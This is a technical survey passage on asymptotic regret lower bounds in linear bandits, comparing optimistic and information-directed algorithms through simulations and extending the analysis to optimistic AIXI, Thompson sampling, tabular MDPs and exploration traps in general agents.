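In a contextual bandit, the set of available arms changes from round to round. For example, a website may have different articles to recommend to different groups of users. Hao and colleagues assume a finite number of such contexts, which appear at random and share a single θ. The lower bound has the same form as before, but the plan now specifies how often to play each arm in each context.

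Their algorithm updates its estimates and recomputes the plan as it goes, unlike the three-phase strategy, which they criticize because it "barely updates its estimates". If the current arms all meet the precision requirement, the algorithm plays the one that looks best. Otherwise, it plays the current arm furthest behind the plan, with a little forced sampling, or acts like LinUCB if none of them is behind. The algorithm is asymptotically optimal when the optimal plan is unique.

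If the best arms of the different contexts together span all d dimensions, the learner can estimate θ without choosing a bad arm on purpose, so c = 0. Hao and colleagues prove that in this case LinUCB's regret stays bounded as n grows.

The constant c doesn't depend on how often each context appears, so it can be misleading in finite time. In one of their simulations, a context that provides free information appears in only 1 per cent of rounds. Waiting for that context is optimal, but the wait is long, and their algorithm did about as well as LinUCB.

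### Simulations on the three-arm problem

Three groups have simulated versions of the three-arm example. All used larger values of ε than the example above and set the second coordinate of x to 2ε or 5ε instead of 16ε, which makes the long-run behaviour appear sooner. The last two columns of the table give the regret constants for a learner that gets all its evidence from e2 and for one that gets it all from x, calculated from the lower-bound formula for Gaussian noise. The smaller is the optimal constant.

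| Simulation | Arm x | ε | Noise variance | Constant using e2 | Constant using x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | (1 − ε, 5ε) | 0.1 | 1 | 50 | 20 |
| | | 0.2 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Kirschner and colleagues | (1 − ε, 2ε) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 20 |
| *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* | (1 − ε, 2ε) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| | | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1 |
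| | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 2 |

Hao and colleagues averaged over 100 runs and found that LinUCB had much higher regret than their algorithm. They attribute this to LinUCB playing e2 too rarely. But at the values of ε they used, playing x gives the same evidence for less regret than playing e2, and this would reverse only if ε were below 0.04. The experiment therefore doesn't test the effect that the counterexample describes. Jun and Zhang also point out that in these results Hao and colleagues' algorithm does worse than LinUCB for about the first 2,000 rounds.

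The version with x = (1 − ε, 2ε) does test it, although it is milder than the case in the original proof. With noise of variance 1, the optimal plan needs 8 log n pulls of e2 instead of 512 log n. (Kirschner and colleagues give 64 for this constant, but Lattimore and Szepesvári's formula gives 2 × 2² = 8.) The proof limits an optimistic algorithm with a = 2 to 8 log n pulls of e2, which is as many as the optimal plan needs, so it no longer guarantees that the algorithm fails.

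In experiments by Kirschner and colleagues, with 100 repetitions of a million rounds each, LinUCB's regret grew faster than the optimal rate. IDS reached the optimal rate after about 100,000 rounds and ended with much lower regret than LinUCB. SOLID, which is also asymptotically optimal, reached that rate after about 10,000 rounds. But a version of SOLID tuned for short horizons did not reach it, and Kirschner and colleagues could not explain why.

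In *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits*, Jie Bian and Vincent Tan tested a family of algorithms called LinIMED. These extend IMED, an asymptotically optimal method for independent arms. For every arm except the best-looking one, LinIMED computes the index

Δ̂² / w² + log(1/w²)

where Δ̂ is the arm's estimated gap and w is the width of its confidence interval. The best-looking arm has an index without the first term, and the learner plays the arm with the lowest index. An arm therefore scores well if its estimated gap is small or the learner knows little about it.

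Bian and Tan ran each algorithm 10 times for a million rounds. All the LinIMED variants had much lower regret than LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling, and the best variant, LinIMED-3, was comparable to IDS. The optimal constant of 0.08 corresponds to a regret of about 1.1 over a million rounds. A learner that relied on x alone would have a regret of about 5.5, 14 or 28, depending on ε.

Bian and Tan attribute the good results to the first term of the index, which resembles the information ratio. But the index depends only on an arm's own gap and uncertainty, and doesn't measure what a pull would reveal about other arms. They leave making LinIMED asymptotically optimal to future work, so these results don't show that it would keep its advantage in the long run.

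### Work since 2025

The constant c(A, θ) is still the benchmark for long-run regret. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) derives the log n lower bound for linear bandits as a special case of a result for general structured bandits.

The same finite-time difficulty arises in the related problem of finding a good arm when regret doesn't matter. *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2026) explains that bounds on the number of pulls for this problem have the form H₁ log(1/δ) + H₂, where δ is now the permitted probability of error. An algorithm from 2019 is close to optimal in the first term but can have a very large second term, which a 2020 algorithm was designed to reduce.

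*Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (2025) uses a standard between worst-case and long-run analysis. It compares an algorithm's regret at θ with its competitors' regret on problems that approach θ as n grows. An algorithm meets the standard if every competitor's regret is at least as large, up to a constant factor, on some such sequence of problems. The algorithm E2TC meets it when the arms form an ellipsoid. This goal differs from attaining c(A, θ), which concerns a finite set of arms and a single fixed θ.

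## What the result means for optimistic AIXI and other general agents

The bandit result is also relevant to much more general agents, because optimism is one of the main remedies for an agent that explores too little. The best-known of these is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an idealized, uncomputable agent. Pulling a bandit's arms doesn't change them, but AIXI faces environments where any action can change everything that follows, and where the next observation and reward may depend on the whole history. AIXI tries to maximize value, the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k for some discount factor γ below 1.

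### Why AIXI can stop exploring too early

AIXI gives every computable environment ν a prior weight w(ν) and predicts with the weighted mixture ξ = Σ w(ν)ν. It follows the policy with the highest value under ξ. Such a policy can include experiments, such as trying an action and continuing only if the reward is high. AIXI therefore explores when it expects to gain from doing so. But that expectation comes from the prior, and if AIXI decides not to explore, it never gets the evidence that would correct a bad prior.

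Sunehag and Hutter (2015) illustrate this in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* with a line of six states. The agent starts at the left end, where the reward is 0. The four states in the middle have a reward of −1, and the right end has a reward of either +1 or −1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent gives the two possibilities equal weight. Walking to the right end is worth about 3.1 if the reward there is +1. If it is −1, the agent has to walk back, and the trip is worth about −6.1. The average is −1.5, so AIXI stays where it is. It learns nothing by staying there, so it never leaves, even if the reward at the right end is +1.

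*On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) reports that a bad enough prior can make a Bayesian agent follow almost any policy that yields some reward. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would at least come to act optimally on average over time in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau proved this false, as *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) recounts.

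### Optimistic AIXI

Optimistic AIXI holds a finite set Ξ of beliefs instead of one. Each belief is a complete probabilistic model of the environment, and it can itself be a mixture like AIXI's. At each step the agent:

1. finds the policy π and the belief ξ in Ξ that together promise the highest value from the current history,
2. takes the first action of that policy,
3. updates every belief on the resulting observation and reward, and starts again.

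In the line example, the agent could add a second belief that gives the +1 reward a weight of 0.9. Under that belief the trip is worth about 2.2, so the agent goes and looks.

Sunehag and Hutter justify this behaviour with axioms about betting. The standard axioms require an agent to accept a bet exactly when it would reject the opposite side. An agent that satisfies these axioms has a single probability distribution and maximizes expected reward, as AIXI does. Sunehag and Hutter require only that the agent accept at least one side, and they allow it to accept both. The agent then has a set of probability distributions and accepts a bet if any of them makes it favourable. They allow it to accept both sides because an agent may have to accept a bet to learn its outcome, and what it learns early can increase its later earnings.

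Their Theorem 21 guarantees that optimistic AIXI eventually acts almost optimally, under two conditions:

- Every belief in Ξ dominates the truth. That is, there is a constant c > 0 such that the belief gives every event at least c times its true probability.
- From some time on, at least one belief is always as hopeful as the truth. The best value achievable under that belief is at least the best value achievable in the real environment.

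Then, with probability 1, the gap between the agent's value and the best value achievable from its current history tends to zero.

The proof relies on a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. Because each belief dominates the truth, its predictions about the policy the agent is following converge to the correct ones, though it can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. The value the agent predicts for itself therefore approaches the value it gets. By the second condition, the predicted value is at least the best achievable, so the value it gets must approach the best achievable.

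The second condition is harder to meet. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* shows that, for all reasonable discount functions, no agent achieves this kind of optimality in every deterministic computable environment, so no finite set of beliefs satisfies both conditions in all these environments.

### Two meanings of "asymptotically optimal"

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) does not contradict Lattimore and Szepesvári's result, because the two papers define asymptotic optimality differently. Sunehag and Hutter ask whether an agent's discounted value, from its current situation onward, converges to the best achievable. Lattimore and Szepesvári ask how much total reward the learner has lost since the start, and whether the constant multiplying log n in that loss is as small as possible.

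An agent can succeed by the value standard and still fail by the regret standard. In the three-arm example, the optimistic algorithm's regret constant is at least about 19,700, while the optimal constant is 512. After a trillion rounds, these correspond to losses of about 544,000 and 14,000. Both losses average less than a millionth per round and both averages tend to zero, so a standard based only on the limit of the value can't distinguish the two algorithms.

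The two standards can even conflict. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* distinguishes weak optimality, which lets an agent explore forever but less and less often, from strong optimality, which requires it to stop eventually. Theorem 21 gives the strong form. A consistent learner in the three-arm problem can't be strongly optimal, because the evidence it needs grows without limit, like log n. It therefore has to keep pulling e2 or x, and each pull lowers its value at that moment by a fixed amount.

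Sunehag and Hutter's 2012 theorems concern a finite list of candidate environments, one of which is true. If the candidates are deterministic, the optimistic agent picks the one with the highest predicted return and follows the best plan for it until an observation contradicts it. Either the agent gets the predicted return, which is at least the best achievable in the true environment, or it eliminates a candidate. With 100 candidates, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the agent's expected return is more than 0.1 below the best achievable on at most about 4,600 steps.

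Random environments are harder because an observation rarely rules out a candidate completely. The agent instead permanently drops any candidate whose likelihood falls below a fraction z of the highest. With m candidates, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − z(m − 1). When it fails, the agent may have dropped the true environment and may lose a fixed amount in every round. The theorem therefore doesn't establish consistency, which the bandit analysis assumes.

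### Is it irrational to choose a dominated option?

The two lines of work conflict most directly over options that are certainly bad. Sunehag and Hutter consider an agent with one option that returns between 0 and 0.3 and another that returns between 0.7 and 0.8. They say the agent "should have no interest in the first option", since its best case is worse than the other's worst case. But an optimist may reasonably try an option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85.

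Sunehag and Hutter criticize agents with phases of pure exploration, such as MERL and BayesExp. MERL runs tests whenever its remaining candidate environments disagree enough, while BayesExp alternates between maximizing reward and maximizing expected information. Sunehag and Hutter call both agents irrational, even by their own weakened axioms of rationality.

The arm e2 is a dominated option of this kind, yet the optimal plan keeps pulling it. So an arm can be worth choosing even when its highest plausible reward is below another arm's lowest.

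Sunehag and Hutter are right if "return" means the total reward of a complete plan, including everything the agent does later with what it has learned. In that case, a plan whose best possible total is below another's worst is not worth choosing. The three-arm example refutes their claim only if "return" means the immediate reward, or the reward over a horizon too short for the agent to benefit from the information. The short-horizon case matters because Sunehag and Hutter designed their framework for agents that plan over much shorter periods than the agents' designers care about.

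How far the bandit result applies to their framework also depends on what the beliefs contain. The following is an inference from the definitions, since Lattimore and Szepesvári prove nothing about AIXI.

Suppose first that each belief is a single, fully specified environment. Take the three arms and two candidates for θ, (1, 0) and (1, 1/8), of which (1, 0) is true:

| Candidate | Mean of e1 | Mean of e2 | Mean of x |
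|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| (1, 1/8) | 1 | 0.125 | 1.0001 |

Within either candidate there is nothing left to learn, so the best policy just plays the best arm. Information has no value in any plan that the agent considers. The more hopeful candidate is (1, 1/8), so the agent plays x until it can drop that candidate. With z = 0.001 this takes about 345 million pulls and costs about 34,500 in regret. Pulling e2 would settle the matter in about 880 pulls, at a cost of about 880. The optimist never pulls e2, because neither candidate makes it the best arm. It does become optimal in value once it has dropped the false candidate, but its regret is 39 times as large as necessary. (The example uses Gaussian noise, whereas the 2012 theorems assume finitely many possible rewards.)

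Now suppose a belief is a mixture giving each candidate a weight of one half. Under this belief, an agent can plan to pull e2 for a while and then commit to whichever of e1 and x turns out better. Over a long enough horizon, this plan beats playing x from the start, so pulling e2 is rational even by the strict axioms. The bandit proof doesn't apply here because it assumes that the optimist values e2 only for the reward e2 itself might bring.

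But when the agent has several mixtures to choose from, choosing the most optimistic one still tends to delay informative actions that sacrifice reward, although it needn't prevent them. If another mixture gives (1, 1/8) a weight of 0.999, it predicts more reward than the evenly divided one, so the agent acts on it. Under that mixture, x is almost certainly the best action, so the agent has little reason to give up reward for information. It may turn to e2 only after many pulls of x have lowered that weight.

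Discounting also affects whether exploring e2 is worthwhile. Always playing x loses 0.0001 per round. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 looks about 100 rounds ahead, so it would gain at most 0.01 by finding out that e1 is better, while a single pull of e2 loses 1. The agent would have to look about 9 million rounds ahead to make up for the loss from the 880 pulls. For an agent with a shorter horizon, neglecting e2 is the right decision. The bandit analysis doesn't use discounting, and its θ can be any vector instead of one from a finite list.

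### How Leike and colleagues read the result

Leike and colleagues, including Lattimore and Hutter, take the bandit result as a sign that there is "something fundamentally flawed about both Thompson sampling and optimism", because neither keeps choosing actions that are informative but clearly suboptimal.

The same paper reports a positive theorem about Thompson sampling. The agent samples an environment, follows the best policy for it until it has covered most of the discounted future, and then samples again. For any countable class of environments that contains the true one, the expected difference between the agent's value and the best achievable value tends to zero. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets further assumptions, its regret grows more slowly than n.

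The theorem and the criticism are compatible. The theorem allows regret of order √n, or even n/log n, because both grow more slowly than n, and either is far more than a large constant times log n.

Leike and colleagues also criticize the alternatives. They object that BayesExp learns about every part of the environment, including parts it knows to have low reward. They consider information-directed sampling more sensible, but call its trade-off artificial because reward and information have different units. In the long-run analysis of bandits, however, the lower bound gives a conversion rate between the two, in regret per unit of evidence, and the later version of information-directed sampling in effect uses it.

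### Does the problem arise in tabular Markov decision processes?

Leike and colleagues add that theorists had overlooked the problem because it does not exist in ordinary multi-armed bandits or tabular Markov decision processes (MDPs). In an MDP, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. An MDP is tabular if it has finitely many states and actions and the learner has to learn about each state-action pair separately. Later lower bounds support their claim about tabular MDPs in some cases but not all.

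*Exploration in Structured Reinforcement Learning* (Ok, Proutiere and Tranos, 2018) provides the best support. It studies ergodic MDPs, in which the learner keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows. If the MDP has no further structure, the learner has to rule out only alternatives that differ from the true MDP at a single state and action. It then has to try each suboptimal action in each state enough times, and trying one can't replace trying another, as with independent arms. If the rewards or transitions share structure, trying one action can again give information about others, as it does in a linear bandit, which is an MDP with one state and linear rewards.

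Without ergodicity, the learner must also reach the states it needs to explore. Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric (2021), in *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs*, show that exploration still separates into independent quotas if optimal play visits every state. Otherwise, the lower bound must account for how the learner reaches each state. In their example of a binary tree with 1,023 states and two actions, the lower bound is at least 2,046/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. A calculation that ignores the need to reach states gives only 20/Δ.

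When the transitions are known, their bound closely resembles c(A, θ), with whole policies in place of arms. There are far more policies than unknown rewards, so trying one policy gives information about many others. Unlike a linear bandit learner, the agent sees the reward of each step, not just the total.

Dann, Mohri and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Value-Function Gaps*, contradict the broad form of the remark. They prove that optimistic algorithms can fail to attain the lower bound even in tabular MDPs with deterministic transitions, unless the optimal policy is unique. In their counterexample, regret of order log K/ε over K episodes is possible, but an optimistic algorithm whose confidence level is tuned to K has regret larger by a factor of order S, the number of states. The cause differs somewhat from the three-arm case. The lower bound includes no regret for learning about states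 and actions that some optimal policy visits, but an optimistic algorithm may also visit them after a suboptimal action, which adds regret.

Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, found that the bound becomes much more complex in communicating MDPs, where the agent can get from any state to any other but need not visit them all. A consistent agent has to visit every optimal region more often than the suboptimal ones, since a region it neglects might contain something better.

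Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, then gave an algorithm that attains the optimal constant. When it lacks information, it follows an exploration policy chosen to lose as little reward as possible per unit of evidence. Sunehag and Hutter object to MERL and BayesExp playing suboptimally to learn. Boone's algorithm also does this deliberately, but it takes the lost reward into account.

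The remark by Leike and colleagues therefore holds for unstructured MDPs in which ordinary play reaches every state, but not for all tabular MDPs.

### Exploring without optimism, and the danger of traps

General agents can also explore without optimism. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI, an agent that predicts its future reward directly instead of modelling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a fixed probability it picks one at random. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, its value eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best achievable. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true distribution of its returns.

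Here too, good value does not imply low regret. In the three-arm problem, an agent that acts at random in 1 per cent of rounds loses about 0.0033 per round on average from exploration alone. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to n, which is faster than log n.

In general environments, exploration can also do permanent damage. In Hutter's example, one action leads to the highest reward forever and the other to the lowest, but nothing indicates which is which, so no agent can guarantee a good outcome. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap because it might contain a hidden treasure. Once in a trap, the agent counts as optimal because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

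Sunehag and Hutter suggest a partial safeguard in which the agent first rules out any action that would be disastrous in some environment it considers possible, then chooses optimistically among the rest. In Hutter's example this would rule out both actions, and the agent would have to reconsider them. A linear bandit has no traps, since pulling e2 loses at most one round's reward and leaves every later choice open. The argument for pulling a bad arm to gain information depends on this, so it doesn't carry over to actions the agent can't undo.
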